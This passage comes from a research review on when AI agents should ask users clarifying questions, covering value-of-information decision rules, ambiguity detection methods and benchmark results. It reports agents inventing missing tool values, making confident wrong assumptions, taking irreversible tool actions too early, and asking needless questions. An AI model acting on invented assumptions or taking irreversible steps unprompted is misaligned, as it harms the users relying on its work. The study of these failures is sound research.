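The employee who asks for the top ten customers usually knows whether "top" means revenue or number of orders. The agent can get this information by asking, but not by running extra copies of itself. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a vote among even very many copies gives only 60% of employees the list they want. If the agent first asks "By revenue or by number of orders?" and every employee answers accurately, a single copy that follows the answer correctly gives all of them the list they want.

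Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that no model, however capable, can resolve this kind of ambiguity without outside input. But questions take up the user's time. According to *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), researchers commonly treat clarification as an effective remedy and overlook the long, frustrating conversations it can cause.

### The value-of-information rule

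In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before acting. Dong and colleagues apply this idea, which dates from the 1960s, to language-model agents. The agent has a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each thing the user might want, θ. The utility U(θ, a) measures how well action a serves a user who wants θ. If the agent acts at once, the best result it can expect is

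V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it asks question q and receives answer y, its belief changes to b_y. The value of the question is the expected result after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

For the customer list, let L be the loss from a wrong list and c the cost of asking. An agent that assumes revenue fails the 40% of employees who mean number of orders, so its expected loss is 0.4L. An accurate answer removes that loss, so the agent should ask when

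0.4 × L > c

If a wrong list wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one minute, the question is worth 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong list wastes only two minutes, the question is worth 0.8 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Answers are sometimes wrong, which lowers the question's value. If 10% of employees answered wrongly, the question would be worth 0.3L.

The losses may also differ between users. Suppose a wrong list wastes 10 minutes for employees who wanted revenue and 60 minutes for those who wanted number of orders. The expected loss is then 24 minutes (0.4 × 60) if the agent assumes revenue and 6 minutes (0.6 × 10) if it assumes number of orders. The agent's best guess is now the less common reading, and the question is worth 6 minutes.

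The 40% in the rule is a share of users. An agent that used the share of its samples instead would put the chance of a wrong list at 5%. If a wrong list wasted 15 minutes, the agent would value the question at 0.75 minutes instead of the correct 6, and would not ask.

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues compared the two rules on several tasks, including guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease, where a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With the same penalty for each question, their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the threshold rule would have stopped.

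Across all tasks and costs, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the alternatives for each condition. It did worse when the cost of asking was high. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that never asked scored 0 at the highest cost, while the rule scored −0.96. With accurate probabilities, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the agent probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The agent got its probabilities by prompting the model, and they were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The researchers also supplied the candidate questions, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to come up with its own.

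### Alternatives to asking

An agent can sometimes protect the user without asking a question. The table compares four options for the customer list, again assuming that an unnoticed wrong list wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one minute.

| What the agent does | Expected cost to the employee |
|---|---|
| Assumes revenue without saying so | 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes |
| Asks first | 1 minute |
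| Delivers both lists, and the employee takes half a minute to choose | 0.5 minutes |
| Assumes revenue and says so. Of the employees who wanted number of orders, 90% notice and spend 2 minutes getting a new list | 0.4 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30) = 1.9 minutes |

Stating the assumption works well if users read it. If every user noticed the mismatch, this option would take 0.8 minutes and be better than asking.

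Delivering both lists is the easiest option here, but it becomes impractical as the choices multiply, since four independent two-way choices would produce 16 lists. It also does not help with most underspecified instructions. The agent cannot prepare a list for every possible loyalty discount rule, so it has to ask or look the rule up. Saparina and Lapata suggest a compromise for ambiguous requests, in which the system shows the user the interpretations, possibly with their answers, and asks the user to pick one.

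The agent can also choose an action that the user can undo. If the next task is to invite the ten customers to an event, it can save the invitations as drafts. If the ranking is wrong, the employee then only has to correct the drafts, whereas sent invitations are hard to withdraw. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that agents that use their tools too early may make irreversible mistakes. Under the value-of-information rule, L rises sharply at the first step that nobody can reverse, so a question that was not worth asking earlier may be worth asking before that step.

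### Checking whether several solutions behave differently

To use any of these options, an agent must first recognise that the instruction has more than one reading, which models often fail to do. *Learning to Ask* (2024) found that when an instruction lacked a value that a tool needed, models tended to make one up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a later benchmark on which ten models consistently asked for too little clarification, especially in longer conversations.

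One early detection method looks for disagreement among samples. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, applied it to instructions for writing short programs. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the requested program, and the system makes many more by altering them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number.
2. The model writes several programs from the same instruction.
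3. The system runs every program on the test inputs. If all the outputs match, it treats the instruction as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If the outputs differ, the system groups the programs by their behaviour and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what in the instruction could explain the difference and writes questions for the user.
5. The system adds the questions and answers to the instruction, and the model writes the final program.

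For example, "Write a function to sort a list of elements" does not specify ascending or descending order. If some programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, comparing them reveals that the instruction left this choice open. The system compares what the programs do, so differences in wording or layout do not count as disagreement.

The researchers tested the system with GPT-4 on 427 programming problems. It flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems solved rose from 71% to 81%. A rival system that asked questions about every problem reached 74%. In one example with ChatGPT instead of GPT-4, the rival system asked three uninformative questions about a clear instruction and then wrote an incorrect program, although ChatGPT alone had written a correct one.

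The gain probably overstates the benefit of clarification, because the people who answered the questions could see unit tests with the expected outputs. Their answers may have helped the model with problems that were clear but difficult. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### When every copy agrees

ClarifyGPT asks a question only if the sampled programs behave differently. If all the programs are based on the same misreading, their outputs match, and the system treats the instruction as clear. Checking for disagreement therefore fails in the same cases as voting.

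The two failures are closely linked, as the customer list example shows. Suppose five copies each carry out their own reading correctly, and the agent asks a question whenever their lists differ.

| Share of samples that rank by revenue | Vote of five returns revenue | All five agree, so the agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 9% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 99% | 99.999% | 95% |
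| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When an employee means number of orders, the middle column gives the chance that a vote returns the wrong list. As that chance approaches 100%, the chance that the agent sees no reason to ask does too.

Copies can also disagree when an instruction is clear. If each copy has a 5% chance of a noise error, five copies fail to agree on the right output about 23% of the time. They disagree at the same rate when 5% of samples adopt a second reading, so the rate of disagreement alone can't distinguish noise from ambiguity. With the thank-you note, the copies nearly always differ, although the employee has nothing to clarify.

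### Looking for readings directly

Other methods try to find the possible readings without relying on differences between outputs. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) had a model write a clarifying question and then sampled ten answers a user might give. When the task was to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, the model's question was what type of trunk the speaker meant. Six simulated answers described the back of a car and four described a storage chest.

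The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits if every answer is the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. A six-to-four split gives 0.97 bits. The system asks real users about the inputs with the highest entropy.

This can reveal a reading that does not appear in the outputs. Every copy might rank customers by revenue, but once the model has written "By revenue or by number of orders?", some simulated users may choose number of orders. The method still depends on the model generating that question, and the simulated users reflect the model's guesses about people.

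In tests with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models, Zhang and Choi's method had only modest success. Asking about a random 10% of inputs would be expected to give 10% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Using the method to choose that 10% gave between 6% and 24%, depending on the model and task. The method scored between 50% and 63% at ranking inputs that would benefit from clarification above those that would not, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

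Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about the answer. One model writes several clarified versions of the input, and another answers each version several times. If Y is the answer, X the original input and C the clarification, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

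H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

The first part, called mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received. The second measures how much the answers still vary once the input is clear. Suppose one version of the customer request specifies revenue, the other specifies number of orders, and the model always returns the correct list for each. With equal weights, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it in the first part. If the model instead made arithmetic errors and returned one of two answers at random whatever the clarification, the total would still be 1 bit, but all in the second part. Asking the user a question would help only in the first case.

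Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have marked the ambiguous questions. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random ambiguous question above a random clear one. AmbigInst is a set of instructions the researchers created, and its ambiguities are more obvious.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ordinary samples | 54.9% | 66.0% |
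| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Clarifications written by a model | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Correct clarifications taken from the dataset | 89.8% | 96.7% |

On AmbigQA, disagreement among samples was barely better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. But when the same model, GPT-3.5, received the correct clarifications, its answers separated the two well. This is good evidence that the blind spot exists outside invented examples. The method drops from 89.8% to 71.7% when a model has to think of the readings itself. Some of the ambiguities in AmbigQA appear only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

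Newer methods build the distinction into the agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model before each action to rate its uncertainty about the request and, separately, its confidence in the action. A request scores 0.5 if it leaves open a choice about which the user probably has an unstated preference. This method needs only one copy of the model, so agreement among copies cannot mislead it, but the model has to notice what is missing. Asking the model directly did poorly in Hou and colleagues' test, although current models may do better. *Ask or Assume*, a study of coding agents, separates detecting missing information from writing code.

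Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, detect ambiguity using the definitions of the agent's tools. These usually list the parameters the agent must fill in and the possible values of each. If a tool for searching order records has a "rank by" parameter with the values "revenue" and "orders", both readings are visible even if every copy of the agent would choose revenue. Suri and colleagues keep uncertainty about what the user wants separate from uncertainty in the model's predictions. The method seems well suited to bookings and database searches, but it is less obvious how it would apply to a report or a presentation, where few choices correspond to a parameter.

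### Choosing the most informative question

When an instruction leaves several things open, some questions settle more than others. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing among them. The model proposes possible solutions and several questions, and the system works out which answer each solution implies for each question. It then picks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. With 20 possible solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten and ten provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them 19 and one provides 0.29 bits on average.

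In one experiment, the model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Using this method to choose among five candidate questions worked better than having the model pick the best one itself. Counting all the proposed animals equally also worked better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities, which favoured some animals too strongly. In a second experiment, the questions were test cases for a program, and the method again raised accuracy with fewer questions. In both experiments, the advantage was smaller for more capable models.

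Like ClarifyGPT, this method can miss an ambiguity when every proposed solution interprets the task the same way. If all 20 solutions rank customers by revenue, the question "By revenue or by number of orders?" splits them 20 to zero, so it scores 0 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues reduce this risk by prompting the model to propose a diverse set of solutions. They leave open how an agent should recognise that a task is ambiguous and how it should decide when to stop asking questions.

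The most informative question is not always the most valuable. Asking whether the employee wants a table or a numbered list might provide a full bit of information, but the answer has almost no value if the employee would accept either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that choosing questions by information gain is a special case of the value-of-information rule. The two coincide if the only goal is to reduce uncertainty, asking has no drawback, and acting provides no information. The last condition often fails, since an employee who receives the wrong list may say so.

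Researchers can also train agents to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports that models tend to ask safe, generic questions when they have no explicit signal to reduce uncertainty. The paper's method rewards questions that narrow the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable.

### The price in unnecessary questions

Methods that search directly for readings can find one that no copy adopted, but they also find readings that hardly anyone means. Zhang and Choi give the example "She's from Boston", which could mean Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. An agent that gave every reading equal weight would ask which Boston the speaker meant. Equal weights worked well in the animal game partly because the researchers had chosen the animals arbitrarily, but real requests often have one reading that most users intend.

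Suppose an agent handles 100 instructions, each with a second possible reading. For ten of them, 40% of users mean the second reading, and for the other 90, 2% do. As before, a question takes one minute and an unnoticed mistake wastes 30 minutes.

| When the agent asks | Time spent on questions | Mistakes prevented | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 minutes | 0 | 0 minutes |
| For every instruction with a second reading | 100 minutes | 5.8 | 74 minutes |
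| Only for the ten where 40% mean it | 10 minutes | 4 | 110 minutes |

Asking every time is better than never asking, but the 90 extra questions take 90 minutes and save only 54 minutes. If a mistake wasted two hours instead of 30 minutes, the extra questions would save more time than they take. Researchers therefore need to count unnecessary questions as well as missed ones. *AgentAbstain* does this by pairing tasks where the agent should hold back with similar tasks where it should act.

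To ask only about the ten instructions, the agent needs to know what share of users intends each reading. It can learn this from the answers to earlier questions, but not from a list of readings. If the company records those answers and 98 of the last 100 employees meant revenue by "top", the agent can assume revenue and tell the user it has done so. It should start asking again if a new group of users arrives, such as the warehouse staff, because they may mean something else.

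## Experiments on agents that may ask for clarification

Several research groups have measured how often agents ask for missing information and how much the answers help. In most of their experiments, the researchers remove some information from a complete task instruction and give the full version to a simulated user, a second language model that answers the agent's questions. They then compare how often the agent succeeds with the complete instruction, with the incomplete one, and with the incomplete one when it can ask questions.

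### Shortened software issues

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, the first version of the Ambig-SWE paper, used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. These are real bug reports and feature requests, and the benchmark leaves out issues that lack important details. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each issue, with instructions to make it so abstract that a coding agent could not solve the problem from it. The agents then worked in three settings:

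- In the full setting, the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- In the hidden setting, it received only the summary.
- In the interactive setting, it received the summary and had to question a simulated user who knew the full issue.

The researchers made questions compulsory in the interactive setting because the models rarely asked any otherwise. Unit tests decided whether each repair worked.

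All four models solved significantly more issues after asking, but none did as well as with the full issue.

| Model | Issues solved after asking | As a share of issues solved in the full setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% |

(The solved shares for DeepSeek and Llama are derived from a breakdown in the paper.) Haiku had the largest relative gain from interaction, 74%, going from solving about 15% of the issues to about 27%.

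Some of the gain came from learning which files needed changing rather than what the user wanted. The simulated user knew the file locations, but an agent can also work them out by reading the code. DeepSeek obtained file locations for 31% of the issues and solved 13% of those, compared with 5% of the rest, so more than half of its successes came from issues where it had this help. Sonnet obtained file locations for only 9% of the issues.

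A second experiment tested whether models could tell when to ask for clarification. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, and could choose whether to ask. The researchers tried three prompts, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. A later version of the paper added Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. The table gives each model's result with the prompt that worked best for it.

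| Model | Correct decisions | Asked about a full issue | Failed to ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. With the mildest prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask for clarification on 81% of the summaries. With the most forceful, it asked on 36% of the full issues. DeepSeek asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly, and Qwen never asked with any of the prompts.

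This should have been an easy test, because the summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the full issues. The low scores are therefore more informative than the high ones. A model that recognises a deliberately unhelpful summary may still overlook one missing detail in an otherwise complete instruction.

The models also differed in how they asked. When they had to ask, Qwen averaged six questions and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, but they obtained about the same amount of information by an automated measure. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost identical amounts of information but solved very different shares of the issues, so the benefit of an answer also depends on how well the model uses it.

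### Deleted details in longer tasks

Pu and colleagues removed only one or two details from each instruction. Their final collection, LHAW, has 285 incomplete instructions. Of these, 85 come from TheAgentCompany, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro (programming issues), and 100 from MCP-Atlas (tasks that require choosing and using various software tools). The simulated user knew the deleted text and told the agent to use its own judgment about anything else. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the main score is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

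These are the scores on MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Complete instruction | Details removed | Details removed, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

A task counts as a success if any of the three attempts works, so no method of choosing among those attempts, including a vote, could do better. A perfect choice among three copies of Claude Opus 4.5 would have completed 47% of the tasks without clarifying questions and 78% with them.

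The fall from 100% to 47% probably overstates the effect of the missing details. The three scores of 100% result from choosing tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all completed at least once before. Some of these successes were probably lucky. A model that succeeds in half its attempts at a task will fail three new attempts in a row about 12% of the time, even with complete instructions. The researchers also chose the mix of incomplete instructions, half of which were outcome-critical, meaning that every trial run without the missing information had failed.

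When the models could not ask for clarification, all five scored lower with two details missing than with one. When they could ask, four of the five scored higher with two missing. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, completed 81% of the tasks with two details missing and 74% of those with one. Two missing details may be easier to notice than one, although the two groups contained different tasks.

How often a model asked for clarification depended heavily on the benchmark. Each cell in the next table gives the model's ask rate, followed by the percentage-point change in its score when it could ask.

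| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

(Pu and colleagues define the ask rate as the share of attempts in which the agent asked, but their other figures imply lower shares. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas they count 167 such attempts, which is 56% of 300.)

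GPT-5.2 asked the most on every benchmark, and the Gemini models generally asked the least. On SWE-Bench Pro, asking more raised GPT-5.2 from 69% to 91%, while the other models asked questions on few tasks and gained little. On MCP-Atlas, however, each GPT-5.2 question yielded about half as much improvement as a question from any of the other models. A language model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

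The smaller gains may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the average share of intermediate checkpoints it passed was 7 percentage points higher when it could ask. That difference is about as large as the biggest improvement in the column for TheAgentCompany, although the two scores measure different things.

### When the user is busy

Under the value-of-information rule, an agent should ask fewer questions when the user's time is more valuable. To test whether agents do this, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to the prompt and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks three times with each note. Without asking any questions, it passed 39.3% of the checkpoints on average.

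| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |

The agent did take into account how disruptive a question would be, and it directed its questions fairly well. It asked about once per attempt when the user was waiting and the missing detail was critical to the outcome, but only about once in five attempts when the user was busy and agents could reliably guess the detail.

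Extra questions brought diminishing returns. With no note in the prompt, agents asked 62 more questions than with the busy-user note, and the share of checkpoints they passed was 6.6 percentage points higher. Over 300 attempts, that equals about 20 complete tasks, or one for every three extra questions. The waiting-user note led to another 80 questions but the equivalent of only seven more tasks, or one for every 12 questions. If a question takes one minute, the first 62 are worth asking if a completed task saves the user more than about three minutes, and the next 80 only if it saves more than about 12.

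The notes described the cost in words, and the agent had to judge what counted as a factual failure. Pu and colleagues did not give the agent a cost per question or check its choices against the value-of-information rule, which they leave for future work.

### When the answer arrives

An answer is less useful if the agent has already done work that depends on the missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They used 84 of the incomplete instructions from LHAW and did not let the agents ask questions. Instead, the user sent the missing information unprompted, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

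The message arrived after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions that the same model needed with the complete instruction. The researchers also ran each task with the complete instruction and, separately, with no message. They made three attempts in each condition, 6,048 runs in total. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas. Because the agent did not have to ask for the missing information, the experiment measures the value of that information separately from the agent's skill at noticing that it was missing.

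The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The number of task-model pairs is in brackets.

| Missing information | Complete instruction | No message | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
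| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a run helped almost as much as clarifying it at the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to early choices shaping later work. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis and wanted a CSV file, which spreadsheet programs can open directly. Without clarification, all three models in the example produced JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, so a vote among them would have unanimously chosen the wrong format. When the clarification arrived halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions.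 By 90%, all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

Information about inputs, such as which table holds the customer records, lost its value more gradually. An agent may find the right table by searching the database itself, so it depends less on an early answer.

The samples are too small to locate the drop precisely. The MCP-Atlas scores for goal information come from 18 combinations, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means that nine succeeded instead of 14. The agents also needed only 6 to 20 actions when given a complete instruction, so a message at 10% came after the first action in nearly every case. The result is good evidence for settling the goal before starting a short task, but it does not establish that the first 10% is the best time to ask in every run. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information still helped considerably at 70%.

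The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that any type of clarification in the second half of a run leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Constraint information provided 90% of the way through the run still gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it, and goal and input information also remained useful. The main text states that constraint information helped at every point tested. The best support for the abstract's claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where input information provided at 90% gave a score of 0.25, compared with 0.33 without it, but this difference is about two of the 28 combinations.

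A late answer can waste work even if it improves the result. On TheAgentCompany, when the answer came at the 90% point, about 22% of the agent's earlier actions were ones it did not take when given the complete instruction, compared with none when the answer came at the 10% point. The 22% is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

To find out when models ask on their own, Gulati and colleagues ran another 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, 100 for each of three models. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

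They conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. That seems plausible for short tasks like those in MCP-Atlas, but the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where goal information made no measurable difference at any point. Agents completed only 20% of the goal tasks there even with complete instructions, so clarification could do little to help.

The ask rates may also depend on details of the experiment. Pu and colleagues, who used the same benchmark but a different selection of its tasks and different prompts, measured ask rates of 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

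### Training agents to ask

Prompts can make a model ask more often without making it better at deciding when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), by Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, measures this judgment and examines whether training improves it. Each task contains several blockers, which the agent cannot resolve alone and discovers only as it explores the task. A blocker may be missing information, an ambiguous request or contradictory information.

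The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision P, the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker, with recall R, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Asking about everything does not earn a high Ask-F1 score. If a task has four blockers, an agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four has 100% recall but only 20% precision, so it scores 33%. An agent that asks two questions, each about a different blocker, has 100% precision and 50% recall, so it scores 67%. But Ask-F1 gives every blocker the same weight, whether missing it would spoil the whole task or waste a few seconds of the user's time. An agent following the value-of-information rule might sensibly skip a minor blocker and lose points for it.

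Elfeki and colleagues found three common failure patterns. Some agents held confident but wrong beliefs and did not notice that they lacked information. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made mistakes. A third group asked broad, imprecise questions and did not correct themselves. In the first pattern, as in a shared misreading, nothing prompts the agent to ask.

The researchers then trained a model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which it practised tasks and received rewards based on Ask-F1. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in domains where it had not trained. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, and not just rules for particular subjects. The improvement in other domains supports this, but every task in the benchmark contains blockers, so the model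 may also have learned to expect them. Tests on ordinary tasks with complete instructions would show whether it asks unnecessary questions.

Gulati and colleagues describe several other training approaches, including practice with simulated users and rewards for individual steps. They point out that all treat information as equally useful throughout a run. A model trained this way could learn what to ask but still ask too late.

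Changing the design of the agent can also help. *Ask or Assume* tested a system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, that separates detecting missing information from writing code. The system solved 69.4% of the issues in an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than a standard single-agent system.

### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users in these experiments were easier to question than most people would be, because they had the missing information ready and replied at once. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been more cooperative than real users. Some agents were also warned in the prompt that the user was holding back details or that something critical might be missing, whereas an employee who types "List the top ten customers" gives no such warning.

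Deleting text may also leave gaps that are easier to notice than those in ordinary instructions. Pu and colleagues tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file" and found that this could be especially difficult for agents, which often made confident but incorrect assumptions. All 285 instructions in LHAW use deletion, so agents might ask for clarification less often in practice than they did in these tests.

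The experiments that removed text always left a definite answer to recover, because the original instruction contained it. They therefore measure how well agents recover missing information, not how they handle several valid interpretations. *HiL-Bench* includes ambiguous and contradictory requests, but its designers still had to decide in advance which problems counted as blockers.

A simulated user always gives the answer in the original instruction, so the experiments leave out users who have not yet decided what they want, like the manager in the earlier example, who might pick revenue and then reconsider after seeing the list. The experiments also leave out people who disagree with each other, like the sales director and the warehouse manager.

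To study such cases, researchers would need to watch real people answer an agent's questions and later ask them whether they were satisfied with the result. They could not score the agent's output against an original instruction, because no complete instruction would exist. Observing ordinary work would also show how often instructions have gaps that matter, which the experiments cannot show because the researchers chose how many instructions to make incomplete.

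## What an error rate refers to when the work is open-ended

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. To calculate one, a researcher needs a unit to count, a reference output or acceptance test that shows whether each unit failed, and a population of tasks and users that the units represent. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the unit was one move, the prompted strategy determined the right move, and the population was every move in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

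Suppose the employee of the wholesale company asks an agent to organise an event for the top ten customers. The agent could write the ten invitations in one step or in ten. If one invitation has the wrong date, the error rate for the invitations is 100% if the agent used one step and 10% if it used ten, although the customers receive the same letters. An acceptance test for the evening's programme is hard to write because many programmes would be acceptable. The failure rate for the guest list depends on who asks for it, since the sales department and the warehouse may mean different things by "top".

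### The floor under an ambiguous instruction

When an instruction has several readings, a researcher can average an output's failures over them. Let u(r) be the user share of reading r, and let F(y, r) be 1 if output y is unacceptable under that reading and 0 if it is acceptable. The probability that y fails a randomly chosen user is

E(y) = Σ u(r) F(y, r), summed over all readings r

If the prompt gives no clue to the user's reading and the agent returns output y with probability q(y), its error rate is

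e = Σ q(y) E(y), summed over all outputs y

The error rate e is an average of E(y) over the outputs the agent could return, so it cannot fall below the lowest E(y) among them. With the illustrative shares used earlier, a list ranked by revenue fails 40% of employees, a list ranked by number of orders fails 60%, and no list fails fewer than 40%. The agent that ranks by revenue in 95% of samples satisfies 59% of employees, as calculated earlier, so its error rate is 41%. A more capable model could lower that rate by at most one percentage point, to 40%.

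The floor depends on the instruction and the rules for answering it, not on the agent. It drops to zero if the employee writes "by revenue", or if the agent may return both lists. For a mixture of instructions, the overall floor is the average of the individual floors. In the earlier example of a hundred instructions, 40% of users meant the second reading for ten of them and 2% meant it for the other ninety, so the lowest possible error rate is 5.8%. An agent with a measured error rate of 7% would then have little room for improvement, though this can't be seen from the measured rate alone.

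### Competent judges who disagree

Disagreement among judges also sets a minimum error rate. Suppose one of three experienced sales managers, chosen at random, reviews each thank-you note, and the note counts as a failure if that manager rejects it. For 70% of customers, all three would approve the same note. For the other 30%, two managers want the note to mention the size of the order and the third finds that tactless. Even the best note for those customers fails one time in three, so no agent can have an error rate below 10% (0.30 × 1/3).

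If the company asks all three managers and follows the majority, the floor on the measured error rate falls to zero. This also removes occasional mistaken rejections. But the third manager still dislikes the notes, and the company's choice of standard does not show that this manager was wrong.

Some researchers now treat disagreement among annotators as information about the task instead of noise. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of this work concerns socially subjective questions, such as whether a post is hate speech, but finds that experts also disagree about technical work. Three AI specialists read 289 records of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%,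 and only one marked 56.1%.

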